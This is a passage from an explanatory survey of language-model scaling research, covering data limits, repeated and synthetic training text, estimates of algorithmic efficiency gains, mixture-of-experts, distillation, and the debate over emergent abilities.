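S(w) + σ² |w|²

Memorizing gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so training favors it. But it does badly on a new task unless M is very large.

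With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved as if it had memorized them, and with more it moved towards the general method. Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training sequences without adding tasks, and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, extra training brought the model closer to memorizing, but above it the model moved closer to the general method, even though memorizing would have given a lower training error.

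A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. With 8,192 tasks, more training would therefore push the smaller model towards the general method and the larger one towards memorizing. This suggests that a larger model may need more varied data to learn in context, whereas the usual account is that this ability comes with size. Below the threshold, the smaller model's predictions first approached those of the general method and later moved away from them, much as in-context learning faded in Chan's experiments.

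The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled, while the range of possible tasks grew much faster. A model may therefore need training on only a tiny share of the possible tasks before it can solve new ones. Whether this holds for language is unknown. As Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't clear how to divide web text into tasks and count them, so nobody can say whether GPT-3 was above such a threshold. Neither experiment identifies the circuits that let a language model solve new tasks.

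### Translation in PaLM

Translation allows a more direct test, because researchers can search the training text for translated sentences. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) did this for PaLM in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. Google had trained the 540-billion-parameter model on 780 billion tokens without deliberately including any translation examples.

Researchers used software to label the language of every token and picked out passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, which made up 1.4% of all passages. In a sample of 100 English-French passages, more than half contained no translation, only things like foreign book titles or unrelated text on the same page. A second program converted each sentence into a vector representing its meaning and paired sentences whose vectors were close. It found more than 30 million translation pairs, with at least thousands for every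 language.

The pairs were good enough to train a dedicated French-English translation system. A system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection scored 38.1.

Researchers commonly ask for a translation by writing the name of the language and a colon, as in "French:", and many of the translation pairs in PaLM's training text appeared in this form. Others used the language's own name, as in "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues put that form in the prompt, without examples, PaLM wrote in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%, and its translations out of English improved greatly. Earlier tests without examples had therefore underestimated the model. With five examples in the prompt, the wording made no difference.

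Briakou and colleagues tested whether the pairs mattered by training smaller versions of PaLM, removing one kind of text after another from the training data and replacing each with other text. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
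| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translation pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any mixed-language text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Passages with translation pairs made up only 0.5% of the training examples, but removing them reduced the smaller model's translation score by more than half. Translations that nobody had noticed in the training text therefore explain that model's unexpected ability to translate. The larger model lost only 1.8 points, and it translated better after training on English alone than the smaller model did after training on all the data.

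The English-only result is partly explained by foreign text that the filters missed. The 8-billion model could translate only from languages in the Latin alphabet, where shared spellings help. The search also missed translated phrases shorter than a sentence. But both models trained on the same number of examples, so the larger one must have learned more from whatever traces were left. Tracing an ability to the data explains how a model could have learned it, but not why a larger model can learn it from so much less. Nobody retrained the full PaLM without the translation pairs, so their contribution at 540 billion parameters is unknown.

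### How much human text is left

By the Chinchilla rule, a fivefold increase in compute each year requires about 2.2 times as much training text each year. The amount of text on the web grows much more slowly. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when demand for training text would reach the available supply.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the web from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and the average amount of text on a page, about 7,000 bytes. At roughly four bytes per token, they estimated a total of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10% to 40% of web text, after the removal of duplicates, was good enough to use. They then adjusted upwards because developers can train on the same text several times, which gave the equivalent of about 300 trillion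 tokens. The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens at the time and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, they expected models to use the entire stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) gives an earlier date, saying that general public text could plausibly run out before 2027. The published training-set sizes of open models are smaller than either forecast would suggest. The 2024 trend implies about 58 trillion tokens in 2026, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 trained on little more than half of that. Smaller training sets may reflect stricter selection as much as a shortage of text.

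Some kinds of text are much scarcer than the total amount suggests. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also describes high-quality code, mathematics and medical text as scarce. Because the data determine which abilities a model has at a given loss, a shortage of text in one field can limit the model's ability in that field while its average loss keeps falling.

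### Repeating the same text

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) carried out 400 training runs with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. For a fixed amount of compute, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as fresh text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that they found worthwhile gains up to about 16 passes and none after 40.

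More recent experiments show that the limit depends on the model and its training budget. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, define the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

Here U is the number of unique tokens, D is the number the model processes in total, and U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss in a single pass. Suppose a model goes through 1 billion tokens four times and ends with the loss that 3.4 billion fresh tokens would have given. Its 3 billion repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as 2.4 billion more fresh tokens would have, so η is 2.4/3, or 0.8.

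In models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, tokens seen in a second pass over the training data were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new tokens after about 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. That is five or six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

A larger model tolerates less repetition of the same text collection because it has fewer unique tokens per parameter. In a separate set of runs, the loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters, but after only 4 for one with 2 billion. Some heavily repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single pass would have given. Formulas like Muennighoff's cannot represent this rise in loss because, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, they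 replace the token count in the Chinchilla formula with an "effective" count, which grows ever more slowly towards a ceiling but never shrinks.

The timing of the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong trained on one block of text several times in a row before moving to the next, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the repeats out. Better methods can offset some of the harm from repetition. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that masking random parts of the input during training helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. In post-training, repetition may even be preferable to new data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating examples of long written-out reasoning had an advantage over adding more of them.

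Most of these measurements are of loss, and repetition could affect abilities in ways that loss does not measure. In Chan's picture experiments, enough repetition made some models switch from using the context to relying on memory. Chai and Xiong did not test whether this happens in language models.

### Synthetic text

Developers can also have models write new training text. One method is to rephrase existing web pages, which gives a model the same content in different words. Another is to generate problems whose solutions a program can check, such as calculations or code. Epoch AI expects this second kind of synthetic data, together with images and video, to keep training going after public text runs out.

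Outside such fields, quality is harder to ensure. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) argues that nobody can reliably verify synthetic text on open-ended subjects, and that it is less varied than human writing. If each generation of models learns from the output of the last, these defects can accumulate, resulting in what researchers call model collapse. *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* (Live Science, May 2026) describes an early stage in which a model loses rare information and a late stage in which it produces gibberish.

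Chance alone can start the process. If a word makes up one token in a million and a model writes a million tokens, the probability that the word never appears is 37%. If it doesn't appear, a successor trained only on this text has no example of the word, and neither does any model after it.

Mixing in human text interrupts this collapse. Yasser Roudi of King's College London and colleagues proved that, in simple statistical models such as the bell curve, a single human-made data point among otherwise synthetic data could prevent it. But one data point could not preserve all the rare facts a language model might lose. Live Science notes that collapse has not occurred in any AI system in public use.

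Developers who collect text from the web now also collect AI-generated text, even if they don't intend to. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports that about one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation. A model trained on recent pages therefore learns partly from the writing of earlier models, including their habits and mistakes.

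## How more efficient methods multiply the effect of compute

Better training text, network designs and training procedures all get more performance from the same amount of compute. Researchers measure these improvements as compute-equivalent gains, which Tom Brown of Anthropic called compute multipliers. The gain is the compute an older method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute a newer method needs to reach it.

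Multiplying training compute by the gain over a fixed older method gives the effective compute. Suppose a developer's second model uses five times the compute of the first, and methods with a threefold gain:

First model: 10²⁴ FLOP × 1 = 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute

Second model: 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP × 3 = 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute

The second model should perform as well as one that used the old methods and 15 times the first model's compute. This assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. If the threefold gain comes from several improvements, the developer may also have assumed that their separate gains multiply. Experiments on small models contradict both assumptions.

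### The 22,000-fold estimate

For some time the standard estimate of how much methods had improved came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, many of them at Epoch AI. They analysed hundreds of models and concluded that better methods had reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over the same period.

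The study's formula assumes that methods improve steadily with time, so every developer has equally good methods on any given date. But some developers are ahead of others, and if those with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the study's first author, later conceded that this objection was potentially devastating.

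### Testing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is very weak, typically giving the correct next token a probability of 0.5%.

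| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing the numbers before each step (RMSNorm) | Normalizing them after each step | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for updating the parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside the small networks | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

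Combining the improvements produced a smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues put four older components into the transformer at once and compared it with the modern version. Based on the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient. It was 1.33 times as efficient when they compared fitted curves, and 2.7 times when they compared individual training runs. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a recurrent network of the kind that dominated language modelling before 2017. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

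Their explanation is that how well a component works depends on the components around it. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it in the modern car would overstate how much engines have improved. A developer therefore can't safely rely on Tom Brown's rule that compute multipliers from separate discoveries multiply together without testing those discoveries in combination.

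Gundlach and colleagues could explain only about a 76-fold efficiency gain at this scale, even with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts designs, better tokenizers and better data. A further factor of about 290 remained unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with compute

The missing factor could come from methods that help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted the same kind of curve to both:

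L = 1.9 + A · C^−α

Here C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To halve its avoidable loss, a transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute and an LSTM about 31,000 times as much, so the transformer's advantage grows 18-fold with each halving. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The curves give a ratio of about 77 for the larger training runs of 2017. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the later refinements reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor.

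The transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with the transformer's own compute, C, as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or C^0.39. Five times the compute therefore raises the advantage by a factor of 1.9. Researchers who compare each year's best models with an LSTM will count that factor as progress in methods, although it comes only from more compute.

The measured gain in efficiency therefore depends heavily on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but remains twice that of an ordinary transformer.

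The change from Kaplan's way of dividing a compute budget to the Chinchilla rule also brings more at larger scale. At about 10²⁰ FLOP the two rules give nearly the same loss, but above that Kaplan's models have far too little text. Gundlach and colleagues combined everything for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352 |
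| From Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. The result is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. The difference may come from better data, better tokenizers or inventions that were not tested.

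The total assumes that the curves, which were fitted to training runs of up to roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, hold over another five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still match the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM may also have had poorer settings than the transformer, which developers have spent years learning to tune. The figure of 3.7 uses DeepMind's published Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues showed to be wrong. The corrected constants give about 2.4.

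The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least among small models, but they don't reliably show how large the total efficiency gain has been. If the growth continues at larger scales, a developer whose compute budget stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better methods, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have brought through faster chips over the same period.

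### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks, called experts. A component called the router chooses only a few of them to process each token.

In a common version, the router scores each expert by comparing the token's vector with a vector for that expert. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the model uses two experts per token. The router drops the two lowest scores and converts the others into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, using the same exponential formula as attention. Only those two experts process the token, and the model multiplies their outputs by the weights and adds the results. The next token may go to a different pair. In most of its layers, DeepSeek-V3 selects eight of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token.

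Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and no one decides which expert should handle which subject. An expert that the router happens to choose early gets more training and improves, so the router chooses it more often, and a few experts can end up processing nearly everything. Developers prevent this by penalizing uneven use of the experts or by lowering the scores of overused ones.

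The design saves compute because the number of operations depends only on the experts in use. A developer can lower the loss by adding parameters while leaving the compute per token almost unchanged. But this takes more memory, because the computers must hold all the experts.

Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues took a factor of 2 from earlier studies and treated it as constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies, one that found a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and one that found a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. These figures are hard to reconcile, but in both studies the gain increased with compute. If that is right, mixture-of-experts is another method whose value depends on scale, and the factor of 2 is too low for large models.

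### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary pretraining gives the model only the token that actually came next. After "The dogs in the garden", that might be "are". A teacher might give "are" a probability of 0.6, "were" 0.3 and "is" 0.01. The student learns to match all these probabilities by minimizing

−Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

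where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. From one position, the student learns that "were" would also fit and that "is" would not. With ordinary text it would need many sentences to learn as much. A simpler version needs only the teacher's written answers, which the student trains on like any other text. A company can do this with a competitor's model, because it doesn't need access to the probabilities.

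An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT, so BERT had to be trained first, and the two models together took more compute than BERT alone. Efficiency calculations usually leave out the compute used to train the original model, which in this case gives a more than 30-fold gain.

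Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability but does less to create new ones. If the best teacher model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, student models can approach its performance with far less, but distillation won't let a developer surpass the teacher by using another 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Data, scale or many small inventions

In early 2026 Ho collected the published estimates of how fast methods become more efficient. For pretraining, the central estimates lay between about threefold and twentyfold a year, but their error bars ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess, made for Epoch AI, was about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He said his estimate might change from one day to the next.

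Ho questioned the usual explanation for such rapid progress, which was that a steady series of inventions each added a little. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs differ in their attention, position encoding and use of experts, but these differences don't obviously explain a gain that large.

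Some researchers attribute most of the progress to data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that developers had moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about, and had spent enormous sums on it. Patel and Han (September 2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public text collection, then trained small models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, because losses on different collections are not comparable.

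Newer text brought a 12.0-fold gain over the six years, and newer recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the two, which is about 44-fold. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period.

How much better text helps depends on the test. The Pile, which contains court opinions, patents and program code, gave much worse results than an older and far smaller collection of web pages, probably because the tests consisted mostly of questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have reversed the order. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room for both good and mediocre text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering improved results at low compute but made them worse when there was enough compute.

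This result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. They measured the loss on one fixed collection of web text, so they could hardly have detected gains from better data. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they could not have detected the gain from adopting the transformer, which was the largest in the other study.

Some evidence still supports the older view. Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of inventions, none from after 2023, and Millidge thought that changes in network design and training had begun to contribute more by 2025. Patel and Han emphasize that many inventions also keep very large training runs from failing. Such an invention may show no gain in a small test, even though a developer could not train a large model without it.

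| Estimate | Period | Gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | about 3 (1.5 to 64) | Formula fitted to published models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | about 2.1 | Small experiments, extrapolated |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | Small experiments, not extrapolated |
| Epoch AI | recent years | about 10 (2 to 50) | Best guess, including post-training |

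The two experimental rates are the lowest partly because neither includes post-training. They also cannot show gains that appear only in large models, except through extrapolation. Ho thinks both data and scale matter, but he gives data more credit for the most recent progress, because models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, and a method that depends on scale brings no extra gain when scale stays the same.

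### Old abilities in smaller and cheaper models

As methods improve, abilities that researchers first saw in a very large model appear in much smaller ones. In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA-13B, which had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, its training took a quarter of GPT-3's compute, yet it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks in Meta's tests. More text per parameter can't fully explain this, since the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a slightly higher loss for LLaMA-13B than for GPT-3 (2.05 against 2.01). Better text probably helped, and LLaMA-13B also had the newer normalization, position encoding and SwiGLU function that Gundlach and colleagues later tested.

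OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did far better on the exam questions of MMLU. Epoch AI used the scores of other GPT models to calculate that this amounts to a twofold to fivefold gain in compute efficiency each year. Over five years, the lower rate makes gpt-oss-20b equivalent to a model trained with about 30 times GPT-3's compute, and the higher rate to one trained with about 3,000 times. The comparison overstates the improvement in pretraining, because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and can work through a question before it answers.

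If an ability first appears in a model with 175 billion parameters, this shows only that the methods of the time needed a model of about that size. Smaller models now catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures.

The cost of reaching a given score has fallen just as quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same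 score for 0.04 cents per question. The cost falls fastest just after a score is first reached, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

The price of using a model can fall without any improvement in methods, because chips get cheaper, companies cut their profit margins, and some sell at a loss to win customers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes for the period from April 2024 to late 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell fivefold to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. To limit the influence of profit margins, they then looked only at open models, which any company can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain of about threefold a year from better methods. That estimate applies to the cost of running a model, and the gain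 in training may differ.

Even so, the cost of running a full benchmark on new models did not fall over that period, and on some tests it rose. The newest models were larger and wrote far more text before answering, which offset the savings.

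## Abilities that appeared suddenly in larger models

Prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more compute, more text and better methods, but scores on particular tasks don't always improve as steadily. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers reported dozens of tasks on which smaller models did no better than guessing while larger ones did well. Researchers still disagree about whether the models changed abruptly or the scoring only made it look that way.

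### Doing a task from the prompt

Before GPT-2, developers usually taught a language model a task by training it further on thousands of examples. GPT-2 could attempt some tasks without this extra training. When OpenAI's researchers gave it a news article followed by "TL;DR:", which people online put before a short summary, it summarised the article. Its summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

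GPT-3 was much better at this. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compared eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters to test how far the improvement depended on size. The models were given three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. Learning a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning.

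The most striking results were in arithmetic. Each model received 2,000 random problems of each kind, with 50 solved examples in the prompt, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the eight models.

| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 4-digit addition | 5-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
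| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 9.3 |

Accuracy on three-digit addition rose by less than one percentage point between the models with 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, then by almost 80 points between 6.7 billion and 175 billion. Other scores rose much more evenly. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the eight models scored 7%, 16%, 27%, 32%, 42%, 52%, 58% and 71%, from smallest to largest.

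OpenAI didn't test any models with between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so its results don't show whether the score for three-digit addition jumped at some size in that range or rose steadily through it.

Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers to three-digit arithmetic problems. They searched its training text for the test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They looked for just two ways of writing each problem, so they may have missed others. But GPT-3's wrong answers suggest that it was calculating, because it often failed to carry a 1.

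The size at which an ability appeared also depended on the prompt. In two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15% with no examples in the prompt, 73% with one, but only 56% with fifty. The largest model scored 77% with no examples and almost 100% with one.

Examples mattered even more when the task was artificial. In one test, the model had to recover a word after random punctuation marks or spaces were inserted between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The largest model succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. But even with examples, it restored words spelled backwards less than 1% of the time.

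### Chain-of-thought prompting

Some prompting methods also worked only with large models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include the intermediate steps, and the model then writes out similar steps before answering a new problem. For a problem in which a bus has 48 passengers, 15 get off and 22 get on, an ordinary example would give only the answer, 55. A chain-of-thought example would also show that 48 − 15 = 33 and 33 + 22 = 55.

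Writing down intermediate results can help a transformer because its fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can perform one after another before it produces a token. It can then use each written result as input for the next step.

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected results on chain-of-thought prompting and many other methods in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). With Google's LaMDA models, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only when training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 used. Instruction tuning, or further training on tasks phrased as instructions, likewise helped only at around 10²³ FLOP, and it made models with up to 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks.

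Much smaller models could benefit from intermediate steps if developers trained them to write the steps for one task. In eight-digit addition, this helped LaMDA models with as few as 40 million parameters, trained with 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about a thousandth of the compute at which chain-of-thought prompting began to help with word problems, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the tasks differ. A model trained on eight-digit addition has thousands of chances to learn the method, while a prompted model must learn it from a few examples.

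### The evidence for emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They took the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay *More Is Different* argued that large systems can have properties that their parts do not reveal. They looked for tasks on which a series of models scored no better than random guessing up to some size, and clearly better beyond it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this improvement.

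Many of the reported cases of emergent abilities came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that researchers around the world contributed. Scores jumped on tests such as unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Jason Wei later published a list of 137 emergent abilities.

The compute at which scores rose above chance varied widely:

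- In three-digit addition and subtraction, GPT-3 models reached this point at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, with 13 billion parameters.
- On the exam questions of MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less were guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did far better.
- On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, only PaLM rose above chance, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

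These figures mark where an ability first became detectable, which may be long before it was useful. The GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters still got more than 90% of the three-digit problems wrong.

Word in Context also shows how misleading results from smaller models could be. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on it at any size, and Brown and colleagues suspected that this was because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. But the largest version of PaLM, which also reads in one direction, beat chance, so a larger model of the same general type was enough.

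An ability counts as emergent under this definition only because someone has tested weaker models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a hypothetical world in which people have only ever used models large enough to have these abilities, so nobody knows that smaller models lack them.

### Smaller models with the same abilities

These abilities depended on more than model size. On the arithmetic test in BIG-bench, GPT-3 models rose above chance at 2 × 10²² training FLOP, but LaMDA models needed about 10²³, five times as much.

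On 14 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model, with 137 billion parameters, scored near chance. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance on all 14, although it had also used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM's training data might explain the difference, because it contained more program code and more languages than LaMDA's. PaLM also split numbers into single digits, which could make arithmetic easier. Nobody retrained the model without these features to find out which mattered, because it would have cost too much.

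Better training lowered other thresholds too. Instruction tuning first seemed to need a model with 68 billion parameters, but another team soon made it work with 11 billion, using a different transformer design. People preferred the answers of an even smaller model, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, to those of much larger models without the same post-training.

Smaller models later learned to do simple arithmetic reliably. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested simple addition and subtraction in four models without instruction tuning. The three smallest, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, got between 98.5% and 100% right. One of these, Llama 3 8B, has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than twice as much compute to train. Its result shows that a model doesn't have to be very large to do simple arithmetic, but doesn't show that a model can learn it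 with less compute.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the reported jumps came from how researchers chose to score the models. If a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model has the same, independent chance of getting each token right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is its accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

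| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

A researcher who counts wrong tokens sees the model improve a great deal between the first row and the second, while one who counts only perfect answers sees almost no improvement at first and then a rapid rise. On a 100-question test, a model that gets 0.1% of answers right has a 91% chance of scoring zero, so it would appear to lack the ability altogether.

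The same reasoning connects these jumps to scaling laws. If the loss per token on a task falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, then the accuracy on an answer of n tokens is roughly

accuracy = exp(−n · (c/N)^a)

where c and a are positive constants. The loss, (c/N)^a, falls smoothly. But the formula multiplies it by the length of the answer and puts it in an exponent, so accuracy on long answers stays near zero until the loss is small.

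Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-bench tasks with apparent jumps, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models that scored near zero. They thought that marking a long answer wrong for any single error explained the jumps only partly, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice questions.

Multiple-choice scoring can also create a jump. A model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability, and none otherwise. With two options, a rise in the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case with a hidden score that rises slowly with scale and a benchmark that reports only whether that score has passed a threshold. For a whole test to show a jump, the hidden scores on many questions have to pass the threshold at about the same scale.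 If some questions are much easier than others, the average score rises gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by asking four models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Performance jumped at larger sizes when they counted only perfect answers, but improved smoothly with size when they counted how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct the same answers. When they generated more test problems, they found that even the smallest model got more answers right than it would by chance.

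Companies kept some of the models with reported jumps private, so "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analysed published BIG-bench results instead of running those models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on Wei's list appeared under two scores, one for multiple-choice questions and one that required the output to match the correct answer exactly. Both are common ways to score a test, so some concentration is to be expected.

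"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) rescored LaMDA's public outputs, replacing the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, and the sudden jumps in performance disappeared. The Brier score uses the probabilities the model gave to the options. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right one. The paper also produced jumps deliberately in small networks that compress and reconstruct pictures. These networks improve smoothly with size, but they appeared to gain the ability suddenly when a picture counted as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff.

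The formula is less exact than the table suggests, because a model's errors are not independent and longer problems are also harder. GPT-3 got 80.4% of three-digit additions right. If only the length of the answer mattered, it would have got about 70% of five-digit additions right, but it got 9.3%. The scoring makes a gradual improvement look abrupt, but it doesn't explain why accuracy on each token improved as fast as it did.

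Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful, stating that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones seem to be mirages.

### A threshold in the loss

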